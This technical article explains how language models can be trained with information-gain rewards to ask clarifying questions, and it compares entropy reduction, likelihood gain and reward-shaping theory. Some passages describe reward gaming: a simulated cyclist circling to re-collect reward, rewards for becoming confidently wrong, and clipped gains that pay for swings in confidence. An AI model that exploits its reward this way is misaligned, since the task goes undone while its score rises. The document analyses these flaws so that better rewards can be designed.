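# Rewarding Questions by How Much They Reduce Uncertainty About the User's Intent

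## Why a model might be paid for each question it asks

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks before acting, because the request could mean more than one thing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, can ask such questions, but their usual training does little to encourage this. Several research groups have tried rewarding models during training for each question they ask, based on how much the user's answer reduces the model's uncertainty about what the user wants. The reward is a number that the training program uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely.

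Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example from finance. A user with a company's table of tax items types, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (A loss carryforward is a past loss that a company may set against later taxable profit.) The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019. A model with only a written instruction to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, and the model answered 131,028, which combines the two years. A model that Li and colleagues had trained with a reward for informative questions asked, "Which period are you asking about?" It learned that the user meant December 31, 2019, and gave the right figure, 73,260.

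Many models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. One example was "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When the researchers asked the questions themselves, the models answered them, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5 percent of their replies to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect this is because training favours replies that human raters find helpful, but they did not test this.

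They used old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Somewhat newer models differ considerably in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three agents each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, which is late if the missing detail affects the early steps.

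Telling a model to ask questions does not make it ask them at the right times. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. When a template forced the model to ask before answering, it asked a question for every request, including the clear ones. When the prompt left the choice to the model, it asked questions on 33 percent of the ambiguous requests and 41 percent of the clear ones, the opposite of what was wanted. Training it to imitate about 1,300 example conversations improved its answers, but the model never asked a question. That leaves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

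### Practising on a simulated user

In Li and colleagues' training loop, the model sees the request and the table. At each turn it can think privately, ask a question, or give its answer. Answering ends the conversation. The training environment also contains the hidden intent, which is what the user actually wants, and the model never sees it. In this example, the user wants the figure for 2019.

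A second language model, the simulated user, answers the questions in place of a person and receives the hidden intent in its instructions. A model fills this role because training requires so many conversations. Li and colleagues update the model being trained up to 300 times, with five attempts at each request. If their batch size of 32 counts requests, that makes up to 48,000 conversations, each with room for three questions.

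A simulated user should withhold details until the model asks for them specifically. If it revealed everything at the first prompt, "Could you tell me more?" would work as well as "Which year?", and training would not favor the more specific question. Li and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the simulated user and instruct it to give no numbers, answer only the one thing asked, push back on vague questions, and stay under 20 words. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves shop or airline customers by calling software tools. A separate model asks a follow-up question when a tool call shows that something is missing, and the simulated customer reveals a detail only if the question is specific and relevant. They argue that with a more forthcoming customer, the model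 would earn its reward without learning to ask.

Such simulated users may not resemble people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a range of simulated users, from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague, emotional or persona-driven ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real participants with 31 simulators on τ-bench. The simulators were "excessively cooperative" and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and the same agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Strict instructions stop a simulated user from giving too much away, but they do not make it act irritable or unsure of what it wants.

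The choice of simulator also affects what a model learns. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a user simulator on human conversations and then used it to train agents in eight environments. Those agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across all nine user models held out for testing. The nine were also language models, so it is still unclear how well the advantage carries over to people.

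### What a single score at the end leaves out

When the conversation ends, the training program scores the result. Li and colleagues measure how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct one. In other tasks, the score may depend on whether a program passes its tests or a booking goes through. This score is the outcome reward, and it is the only reward in the simplest form of training.

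The common way to learn from such scores is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older method it replaced, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO does without that network. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another:

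$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Other terms keep each update small.

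To illustrate GRPO's arithmetic, suppose the model makes four attempts at the carryforward request, and the program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks which period, hears 2019, answers 73,260 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Asks which period, hears 2019, copies the wrong cell | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Asks for more context, learns nothing, answers 131,028 | 0 | −0.58 |
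| D | Answers 131,028 at once | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the last column. A and B contain the same question, but GRPO reinforces it in A and discourages it in B as much as it discourages C's empty question and D's failure to ask. Over many thousands of conversations, the good question should still be reinforced overall, because attempts that contain it succeed more often. But the signal is weak, and it gets weaker with more steps between the question and the result.

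The credit problem is that one score for a long conversation does not show which turn earned it. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, use the example of a user who says "book me a flight next week". The agent has to find out the dates, the departure airport, the budget and how flexible the user is, and then make the booking. If it finds all of that out but gets the booking wrong, it receives no reward. Kong and colleagues call such cases "honorable failures". Conversely, an agent that asks a pointless question and then guesses right receives the full reward, so the pointless question is rewarded too.

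Matters are worse when all the attempts in a group get the same score. Had attempt A also ended in a slip, every reward in the table would be 0, the average would be 0, and so would every advantage. The model would learn nothing from the group, although two of its four attempts asked exactly the right question. The same happens when all four succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update from a group is the contrast between its right and wrong attempts, multiplied by

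$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where G is the number of attempts and k the number that succeed. For four attempts the multiplier is 0.5 when two succeed, 0.43 when one or three do, and 0 when the group is unanimous.

Unanimous groups are common on hard tasks. If the model succeeds with probability p, the G attempts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. A model that succeeds one time in ten gets a unanimous group 66 percent of the time with four attempts, and 59 percent of the time with the five that both Li and Kong use. Nearly all of those groups are unanimous failures. Larger groups would be unanimous less often, but each extra attempt requires another conversation with a simulated user. Kong and colleagues counted the unanimous groups in their training runs and found a great many early on.

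### Paying for what the answer reveals

One remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make learning faster. The model will learn to collect this reward, so giving a fixed amount for every question would teach it to keep asking. Another option is to have a second model grade each step. *DeepSeekMath* tried this for mathematical reasoning, but Li and colleagues point out that such graders usually need training data with a label for every step. Clarifying conversations do not come with these labels. However, the training environment has the hidden intent, or at least the correct final answer, and can use it to judge whether the user's reply brought the model closer to it.

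An information-gain reward scores a question by how much the reply reduces the model's uncertainty about the user's intent. Suppose that before asking, the model considers the two years in the table, 2018 and 2019, equally likely. These probabilities are its belief about the user's intent. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. It is one bit for two equally likely options, two bits for four, and zero when a single option has all the probability. The reply "as of December 31, 2019" reduces the entropy from one bit to almost zero, so the question gained about one bit of information. The reply "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward" doesn't change the model's belief, so the question that produced it gets no reward.

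With such a reward, the question shared by attempts A and B gets the same credit in both, whether or not the final answer is correct, and C's question gets none. Even when all four attempts in a group fail, the rewards for their questions can still be compared.

A language model does not store its belief about the user's intent as a list of possible intents with probabilities, so researchers must extract that belief or find a substitute for it. The belief can also narrow to the wrong intent. If the model ended up assigning nearly all the probability to 2018 when the user meant another year, its entropy would fall just as far as if it had settled on the right year. Some rewards therefore track the probability of the true intent instead of the spread of the belief.

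The idea is much older than language models. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to measure how much we learn from an experiment, based on Claude Shannon's information theory and the experimenter's prior probabilities. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, used expected informativeness to decide which data a learning system should collect next. Deng and colleagues place their method in this tradition, called Bayesian experimental design, with the question as the experiment and the user's reply as the measurement. MacKay warned that all of his criteria assume the right hypothesis is among those being considered. That assumption can fail here too, because a user may want something that isn't among the model's hypotheses.

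Researchers on dialogue systems had been using reinforcement learning and simulated users since the late 1990s, and by 2017 they were training programs to ask questions in picture games. Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, used GuessWhat?!, a game in which a player finds a hidden object in a photograph by asking yes-or-no questions. They rewarded only final success. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Asking the Difficult Questions*, added two rewards for each question in the same game. The first was the rise in the probability that a guessing program gave to the true object, and the second was a small bonus for any question whose answer would not be the same for every object. On new images, their questioner succeeded 60.7 percent of the time, a small improvement over 59.3 percent without the two rewards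 and 58.4 percent for Strub and colleagues' version.

In a related game, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had one program question another to pick an unseen image out of a line-up. The reward for each round was the change in the distance between the questioner's estimate and the true image, so the rewards for a whole game added up to the total improvement. The questioner moved away from the questions people had asked in its training data and towards questions that its particular partner was good at answering. This improved the team's performance, but a questioner trained with one partner may work less well with another.

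Lindley's measure was for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Someone who wants a figure from a table or a seat on a plane cares what the assistant has learned only insofar as it helps get the task done. So it is an open question whether adding a reward for information helps models finish tasks more often than the outcome reward alone. It is also unclear whether the added reward teaches models to ask useful questions, such as "Which period?", or ones that earn the reward without helping the user.

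## Four ways to measure what a question achieved

Researchers have used four main measures to set the reward for a question. Entropy reduction measures how much less spread out the model's belief about the user's intent becomes. Answer-set narrowing depends on how many candidate intents the user's reply rules out. Likelihood gain is the rise in the probability the model assigns to what the user actually wants. The shift in the next action measures how much the reply changes what the model does next. These measures often agree, but they disagree when a model becomes sure of something false. They also require different things from the training environment.

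### Entropy reduction

Suppose a belief b gives the probability b(i) to each possible intent i. Its entropy is

$$H(b) = -\sum_i b(i)\,\log_2 b(i)$$

The term −log₂ b(i) is the surprisal of intent i. The less probable an intent is, the more surprising it would be to learn that it is the true one. Entropy is the average surprisal. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

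The reward for a question is the entropy before it minus the entropy after the reply:

$$H(b_{\text{before}}) - H(b_{\text{after}})$$

The training program can compute the entropy reduction without knowing the hidden intent. *Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) chose it as the reward for a system that recommends films because in practice nobody may know which film would have been right.

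Entropy can also rise. Suppose the model in the tax example gives 2018 a probability of 0.9 and 2019 a probability of 0.1, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. The user then gives a hesitant reply that nine in ten users who want 2019 would give, but only one in ten who want 2018. The two years are now equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit and the reward is −0.53. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) welcomes such negative rewards for models that search for documents, because they discourage searches that confuse the model. But if the user in the tax example did want 2019, the question received a negative reward even though the reply moved the model away from a mistake.

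### Answer-set narrowing

When N candidates are equally likely, the entropy is simply log₂ N, and the reward becomes

$$\log_2 N_{\text{before}} - \log_2 N_{\text{after}}$$

Halving the list of candidates gains one bit, however long the list was. The training program needs the list and a way to tell which candidates each reply rules out. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that asks which object in a video the user means. A separate judge model sees descriptions of all the candidates and the finished conversation, and estimates how many candidates remained after each turn. The score is the total reduction in entropy divided by the starting entropy, so any conversation that narrows the list to a single candidate scores 1.

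Counting candidates leaves out how likely each one was. Suppose one of eight intents has probability 0.93 and the other seven have 0.01 each. A reply that rules out four of the unlikely ones halves the list, which counts as one bit, but the entropy falls by only 0.31 bits.

### Expected and realised gain

A poor question can get a lucky reply. Suppose there are eight equally likely intents, so the entropy is 3 bits, and the model can ask one yes-or-no question. It could ask a 4/4 question, where the answer is yes for four intents and no for the other four, or a 1/7 question, which guesses a single intent.

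| Question | Reply | Probability of the reply | Intents left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 4/4 | No | 1/2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| 1/7 | Yes | 1/8 | 1 | 3 bits |
| 1/7 | No | 7/8 | 7 | 0.19 bits |

The last column gives the realised information gain, which depends on the reply that the user actually gave. The expected information gain is the average over all the replies the user might give, each weighted by its probability:

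$$\text{EIG}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\big[H(b) - H(b_a)\big]$$

Here b_a is the belief after reply a. The 4/4 question has an expected gain of 1 bit. The 1/7 question has an expected gain of 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits, so it is worse even though it sometimes gains three times as much.

Expected gain is never negative if the model updates its belief consistently, even though a single reply can raise the entropy. In the tax example with the hesitant user, the opposite reply was more likely and would have cut the entropy from 0.47 bits to about 0.10. The question's expected gain was about 0.21 bits.

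For yes-or-no questions with reliable answers, the formula reduces to

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p is the share of the probability on the "yes" side. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) uses this version. It is highest for an even split and zero when every candidate would lead to the same answer. *CLARINET* (2024), which is about finding items in a collection, uses a more general form: the entropy of the reply, minus the entropy the reply would still have if the model already knew the intent. The subtraction matters. The reply to "How is your day going?" is hard to predict, but it would be just as hard to predict if the model knew what the user wanted, so the expected gain is zero.

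Expected gain requires a lot of computation. The *CLARINET* method has a language model answer every question on behalf of every candidate, so 20 possible questions and 500 candidates would require 10,000 answers for a single turn. Free text has no complete list of intents or replies to go through, and Deng and colleagues call the direct calculation intractable. They instead use the realised gain from the simulated user's one reply. The average of these gains over many conversations estimates the expected gain.

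Within one small group of attempts, however, luck can decide the comparison. If one attempt asks the 1/7 question and the answer is "yes", it gains more than an attempt that asked the 4/4 question, and GRPO reinforces the worse question. This happens in one case out of eight. The 4/4 question gains more in the other seven, so training should favour it in the long run, but the signal is noisy.

### Likelihood gain

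Likelihood gain requires a reference text, which is either a statement of the hidden intent or the correct final response. The training program compares the log-probability of this text, y*, with and without the user's reply:

$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without the reply})$$

The probabilities come from a language model, the scorer. The training program does not let the scorer write anything. It feeds in the reference text token by token and records the probability the scorer gives to each correct next token, a procedure called teacher forcing. For a text of L tokens following a conversation h, the log-probability is the sum

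$$\log P(y^* \mid h) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y^*_j \mid h,\, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1})$$

Since the text is already known, the scorer can process all its tokens in one pass, which is much quicker than writing a new answer. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) similarly rewarded each question by how much it raised the log-probability that a small neural network gave to the true state of its surroundings.

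With the eight equally likely intents, the true one starts at a probability of 1/8. A 4/4 question raises this to 1/4, a gain of 1 bit. For the 1/7 question, a "yes" raises it to 1, a gain of 3 bits, and a "no" raises it to 1/7, a gain of 0.19 bits. These gains match the table. Entropy reduction, answer-set narrowing and likelihood gain agree here because the intents are equally likely and the replies are reliable.

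Deng and colleagues point out that, by Bayes' rule, likelihood gain can also be written in terms of the reply a:

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid y^*)}{P(a)}$$

A reply therefore gains many bits if users with this intent would give it and most other users would not. A "yes" to the 1/7 question is certain for one intent and has a probability of 1/8 overall, so the ratio is 8 and the gain is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A reply that everybody would give has a ratio of 1 and gains 0 bits.

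Researchers differ over what "without the reply" means. Deng and colleagues compare the conversation after the reply with the conversation before the question. The score after one turn can then serve as the starting score for the next, so each turn needs only one new pass. Li and colleagues keep the question in both versions and remove only the reply. The choice matters when the question contains a guess. For example, asking "Do you mean 2019?" may by itself make a reference text containing "2019" more probable. Deng and colleagues' method would count that increase as information, even though the user had not yet replied. Li and colleagues' method excludes it because the question is in both versions.

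#### Dividing by length

Deng and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens in the reference text, while Li and colleagues do not. Neither choice is right for every case. Suppose the reply settles one word, the year, raising its probability from 0.5 to 1 and leaving the other words unchanged. Without the division, the gain is 1 bit whether the reference text has 5 tokens or 50. With it, the gain is 0.2 bits for the short text and 0.02 for the long one, though the user told the model the same thing. If the reply instead makes every token 10 percent more probable, the short text gains 0.69 bits and the long one 6.9 without the division, and both gain 0.14 with it.

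Dividing by the length of the reference text often makes no difference to training. All the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same request and usually have the same reference text, so the division shrinks all their gains by the same factor. If the training program then divides the gains by their standard deviation, the factor cancels. The division does matter if the program adds the gains to the outcome reward before this step, or cuts off gains above a fixed limit.

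Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, also adjust for length, but they turn the average log-probability back into a probability and reward the plain difference. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and a rise from 0.5 to 1 are both worth one bit on the logarithmic scale, but as plain differences they are worth 0.01 and 0.5. The logarithm therefore gives more credit for early progress towards an intent that looked unlikely, while the plain difference gives most of the credit for the last step. The plain difference also stays between −1 and 1, whereas a logarithmic gain has no lower limit.

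### When a model becomes sure of the wrong intent

Suppose a model starts with four equally likely intents, and after a reply it assigns them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24, so entropy reduction gives a reward of about 1.76 bits whichever intent is true. But likelihood gain is log₂(0.97/0.25), or about 1.96 bits, if the user wants the first intent. If the user wants one of the others, it is log₂(0.01/0.25), or about −4.64 bits.

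Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that, when a model reasons step by step, whether entropy rises or falls does not determine whether the correct answer has become more or less probable. Hu and colleagues note that entropy reduction can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong, and they instead train with a form of likelihood gain.

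How much this matters depends on whether the model's confidence is justified. If the first intent is true 97 percent of the time, the average likelihood gain is 0.97 × 1.96 − 0.03 × 4.64, or 1.76 bits, the same as the entropy reduction. In belief collapse, the model becomes just as confident after a reply that contains no information. Each of the four intents is then still true a quarter of the time, so the average likelihood gain is about −2.99 bits, while entropy reduction is still 1.76 bits.

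Answer-set narrowing has the same weakness as entropy reduction. If the judge wrongly removes the true intent from the list, the question still earns a reward for shortening it.

Likelihood gain requires someone to write down the right answer for every training conversation. This is easy when the answer is a figure in a table. But a user who wants a film for the evening might be happy with any of thirty, and if the reference text names only one, the score doesn't reward getting closer to the others. Even when there is a single right answer, the score depends on its wording. A reply might make "73,260" more probable without raising the probability of "$73.26 million" by much.

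### The shift in the next action

Kong and colleagues avoid the need for a reference text by looking at what the model does after the reply. If its next action consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L, the reward for the question is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h, o, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here π is the model being trained, h is the conversation so far, o is the user's reply, and y_{<k} is the tokens of the action before token k. The placeholder ∅ replaces the reply with the sentence "No information found." The model acts only once, after the real reply. The training program then uses teacher forcing to compute how probable the same action would have been after the placeholder.

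For example, suppose the user replies "2019" and the model then answers with the 2019 figure, which takes four tokens. The reply raises the probability of the first token from 0.4 to 0.8. The other three tokens follow from the first, so their probabilities don't change. The total gain is 1 bit over four tokens, or an average of 0.25 bits per token. Dividing by length matters because the attempts in a group take different actions of different lengths. Without the division, a model could increase its reward by writing more.

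This measure needs no hidden intent, list of candidates or correct answer, and it works equally well for the output of a software tool. It requires extra scoring passes but no extra conversations. However, it measures only whether the reply influenced the model. If the model misreads a reply and ends up in the wrong cell of the table, that reply can score as highly as one that led it to the right cell.

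The placeholder may also inflate the reward. A model that reads "No information found." may be more likely to ask again, which would lower the probability of almost any final answer. Kong and colleagues report that the method is robust to changes in the placeholder, but their theoretical results assume a different baseline, the model's average behaviour over all the replies the user might have given.

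### Choosing the scorer

The simplest way to score likelihood gain is with the model being trained. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) argue that the value of a question depends on who asks it, since a question that is useful to one model may give another no new information. In their guessing game, they add the short prompt "Is the secret" after each reply and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden word as the continuation. Deng and colleagues also use self-scoring, so the reward reflects the trained model's own belief. Their training program treats each reward as a fixed number, so it does not directly adjust the weights to produce a higher score. But the same weights generate the questions and compute the scores, so every update that changes the questions can also change later scores.

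Li and colleagues prevent this drift by using a frozen copy of the model as the scorer. GRPO often keeps such a copy anyway, to keep the trained model close to its starting point. A frozen scorer gives the same conversation the same reward throughout training. But it may undervalue replies that the trained model has since learned to use, and its mistakes persist throughout training.

A third option is to use separate models. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the user's request and calculates entropy from the disagreement between their answers. This takes many model calls, but only while the researchers prepare the training data. The entropy measures how ambiguous the request is for language models in general, which may differ from how uncertain the trained model is.

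If the possible intents form a list, the program can store a probability for each one and update it by Bayes' rule. The entropy is then exact for that list. But MacKay's warning about missing hypotheses applies, because an intent that is not on the list starts with a probability of zero and no reply can raise it.

### Entropy over free text

Such a list rarely exists outside guessing games. The program can have the model write several answers and measure how much they differ, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If a model writes each of them a third of the time, the entropy over the exact wording is 1.58 bits, even though the answer is the same every time.

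Their solution is to group the answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment, or a general-purpose one, makes this judgement. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure in three steps: sample n answers, group them, and calculate the entropy from the number n_i in each group:

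$$-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\log_2\frac{n_i}{n}$$

When three Paris answers fall in one group, the entropy is zero. Computing the reward for a question means running the whole procedure twice, once before the question and once after the reply. With ten answers per run, there are 45 pairs to compare, and each pair may need a check in both directions, so one question could take 20 sampled answers and 180 entailment checks. Likelihood gain needs only one or two scoring passes.

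Small samples also make the entropy look too low, because they miss some of the possible answers. McCabe and colleagues show this for samples of the usual size, about ten. The error is larger when the belief is broad, so it does not cancel when the program subtracts one entropy from the other. For the 4/4 question with eight equally likely intents, ten answers before the question and ten after the reply would give average entropies of about 2.39 and 1.75 bits, even with perfect grouping. The measured gain would be 0.64 bits instead of 1.

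If the scorer's token probabilities are available, the program can weight each group by the probability of its answers instead of their number. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of such methods, notes that this requires some access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model may not have. Hu and colleagues combine weighted groups with likelihood gain by finding the group that matches the correct answer and rewarding the rise in its log-probability. This credits the correct answer in any wording that the sample contains.

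Grouping also requires judgement about what counts as the same answer. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when a television service was launched. Some of its answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The method put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, though the difference probably did not matter. In the tax example, "2019" and "the year to December 31, 2019" mean the same thing for this table, but they would not for a company whose financial year ends in June.

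Varied answers are also an unreliable sign of uncertainty about the user's intent. A model may correctly interpret the year as 2019 and still produce different figures because it reads the table unreliably. Entropy is then high, but asking the user a question would not help. A model that always assumes 2018 gives the same answer every time, so its entropy is zero and a question cannot reduce it. Likelihood gain would still reward the question, because the user's reply makes the right answer more probable.

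The table compares what the four measures require and how they treat a model that becomes sure of the wrong intent.

| Measure | What the training program needs | Work for each question | Reward if the model becomes sure of the wrong intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | A belief over a list of intents, or sampled answers grouped by meaning | Little with a list; repeated sampling and comparison with free text | Positive |
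| Answer-set narrowing | A list of candidates and a way to tell which ones the reply rules out | One count after each reply | Positive |
| Likelihood gain | The hidden intent or correct response as text, and a scorer's token probabilities | One or two scoring passes | Negative |
| Shift in the next action | The model's next action and its token probabilities | One extra scoring pass with the placeholder | Positive if the reply made the next action more probable |

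## What can be proved about information-gain rewards

Adding an information reward to the outcome reward changes the total that training maximises, so the behaviour with the highest total may no longer be the best way to complete the task. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward again on every lap.

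### Shaping rewards that are safe to add

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to rule out such loops. Their method gives every state of the environment a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this reward to each step:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here, s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With such a reward, a cyclist who rides towards the goal and then away again loses what it gained. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies (rules for what to do in each state) are best. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of step-by-step reward has this guarantee.

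The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Over a conversation of T turns, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the model does. If the final potential is also the same for every ending, the shaping adds the same amount to every policy and cannot change which one is best.

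Likelihood gain has this form. The state is the conversation so far, h, together with the hidden intent y*, and the potential is log P(y* | h). Without discounting, the gains in a conversation add up to the final log-probability of the true intent minus the initial one, even though the model cannot observe the potential. With eight equally likely intents at the start, the total cannot exceed 3 bits, however many questions the model asks. Entropy reduction also has this form, with potential −H(b), as does answer-set narrowing, with potential −log₂ N. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Eck and colleagues' extension of the theory to potentials that depend on a belief.

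The match depends on the baseline. Deng and colleagues use the conversation before the question, so each reward is a difference of potentials. Li and colleagues include the question in the baseline, so their rewards omit the change each question causes and no longer add up to the total change over the conversation. Suppose the true year is 2019 and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.5. The question "You mean 2018, right?" lowers this to 0.2, and the reply "No, 2019" raises it to 1. Deng and colleagues' method credits the question with 1 bit. Li and colleagues' method credits it with 2.32 bits, 1.32 of which only reverse the drop that the question caused.

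### Where the guarantee fails

A conversation can end with the true intent at a probability of 0.5 or 0.99, so the final potential can differ between endings. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this can give a worse ending a higher total reward. In its example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of 0 and no discounting, the first ending totals 110 and the second totals 1,000.

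For likelihood gain, the remaining term is a bonus for the final belief. Suppose the program adds 0.1 to the reward for each nat gained. One policy completes the task 90 percent of the time and ends by assigning the true intent a probability of 0.5. Another spends more turns on questions and ends by assigning it a probability of 1, but completes the task only 85 percent of the time. The second policy's extra 0.69 nats add 0.069 to its reward, more than the 0.05 it loses on the task, so training favours the policy that completes the task less often.

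Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a conversation stops, so that every conversation about the same request has the same total shaping reward. If a GRPO program adds up all the rewards in an attempt before comparing it with the others, subtracting the group average then removes the shaping. Without the remedy, the bonus for the final belief lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt failed, but the theorem does not cover that bonus. With the remedy, shaping can still help a program that credits each turn with all the rewards that follow it, because the potential then acts as a baseline that makes the signal less noisy.

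The theorem also assumes that the potential is a fixed function of the state. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for training models that read evidence over several turns, meets this condition by using a frozen scorer, but a model that scores itself does not. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows the potential to change over time, as long as each step uses the old state's potential when the learner leaves it and the new state's potential when the learner reaches it. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming the guarantee when the potential depends on the learner's own weights. If one version of the weights scores a whole conversation, the gains still add up correctly, but the scores shift during training, so the learner's objective is no longer fixed.

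A third failure comes from cutting negative gains to zero. Auzina and colleagues do this so that the model loses nothing for "temporary decreases in confidence". Consider a conversation in which the probability of the true intent goes from 0.5 to 0.1 and back to 0.5:

| Step | Gain | Gain after clipping at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | −1.61 nats | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | +1.61 nats | 1.61 nats |
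| Total | 0 | 1.61 nats |

The model ends where it began and earns 1.61 nats, more than twice the 0.69 nats for going straight from 0.5 to certainty. Ten such swings in a game of 20 questions would earn 16.1 nats. This is the same mistake as in the cyclist example. The model cannot easily plan these swings because the true intent is hidden from it, and Auzina and colleagues also penalise repeated questions and long games. But clipping also rewards unplanned noise. If uninformative replies raise or lower the log-probability by 0.5 nats with equal chance, the model earns an average of 0.25 nats per reply.

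Capping large gains also means that the rewards may no longer add up to the total gain. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) counts the pieces of information that each question obtains and caps the number so that one lucky question does not dominate the training signal. With a cap of two, one question that obtains four pieces earns half as much as two questions that obtain two each earn together.

Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that shaping does not harm the best policy, not that the model will learn faster. Bahrpeyma finds only partial results on learning speed. The theory also leaves out some effects of neural networks. In experiments by Müller and Kudenko that Bahrpeyma describes, adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although it should make no difference in the idealised setting.

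### When a question can increase uncertainty on average

When a reasoner updates by Bayes' rule, a single reply can raise the entropy of its belief, but the average entropy over all possible replies is never higher than the entropy before the question. The argument has two steps. First, the beliefs after each reply, weighted by the probability of that reply, average out to the belief before the question. In the earlier tax example, the model gives 2018 a probability of 0.9. A hesitant reply has a probability of 0.18 and lowers this to 0.5, while the opposite reply has a probability of 0.82 and raises it to 0.988. The weighted average is 0.9 again. Second, entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of beliefs has at least as much entropy as those beliefs have on average. The belief before the question is such a mixture, so its entropy is at least as high as the average entropy afterwards.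 Hu and colleagues prove the same result for any concave measure of uncertainty.

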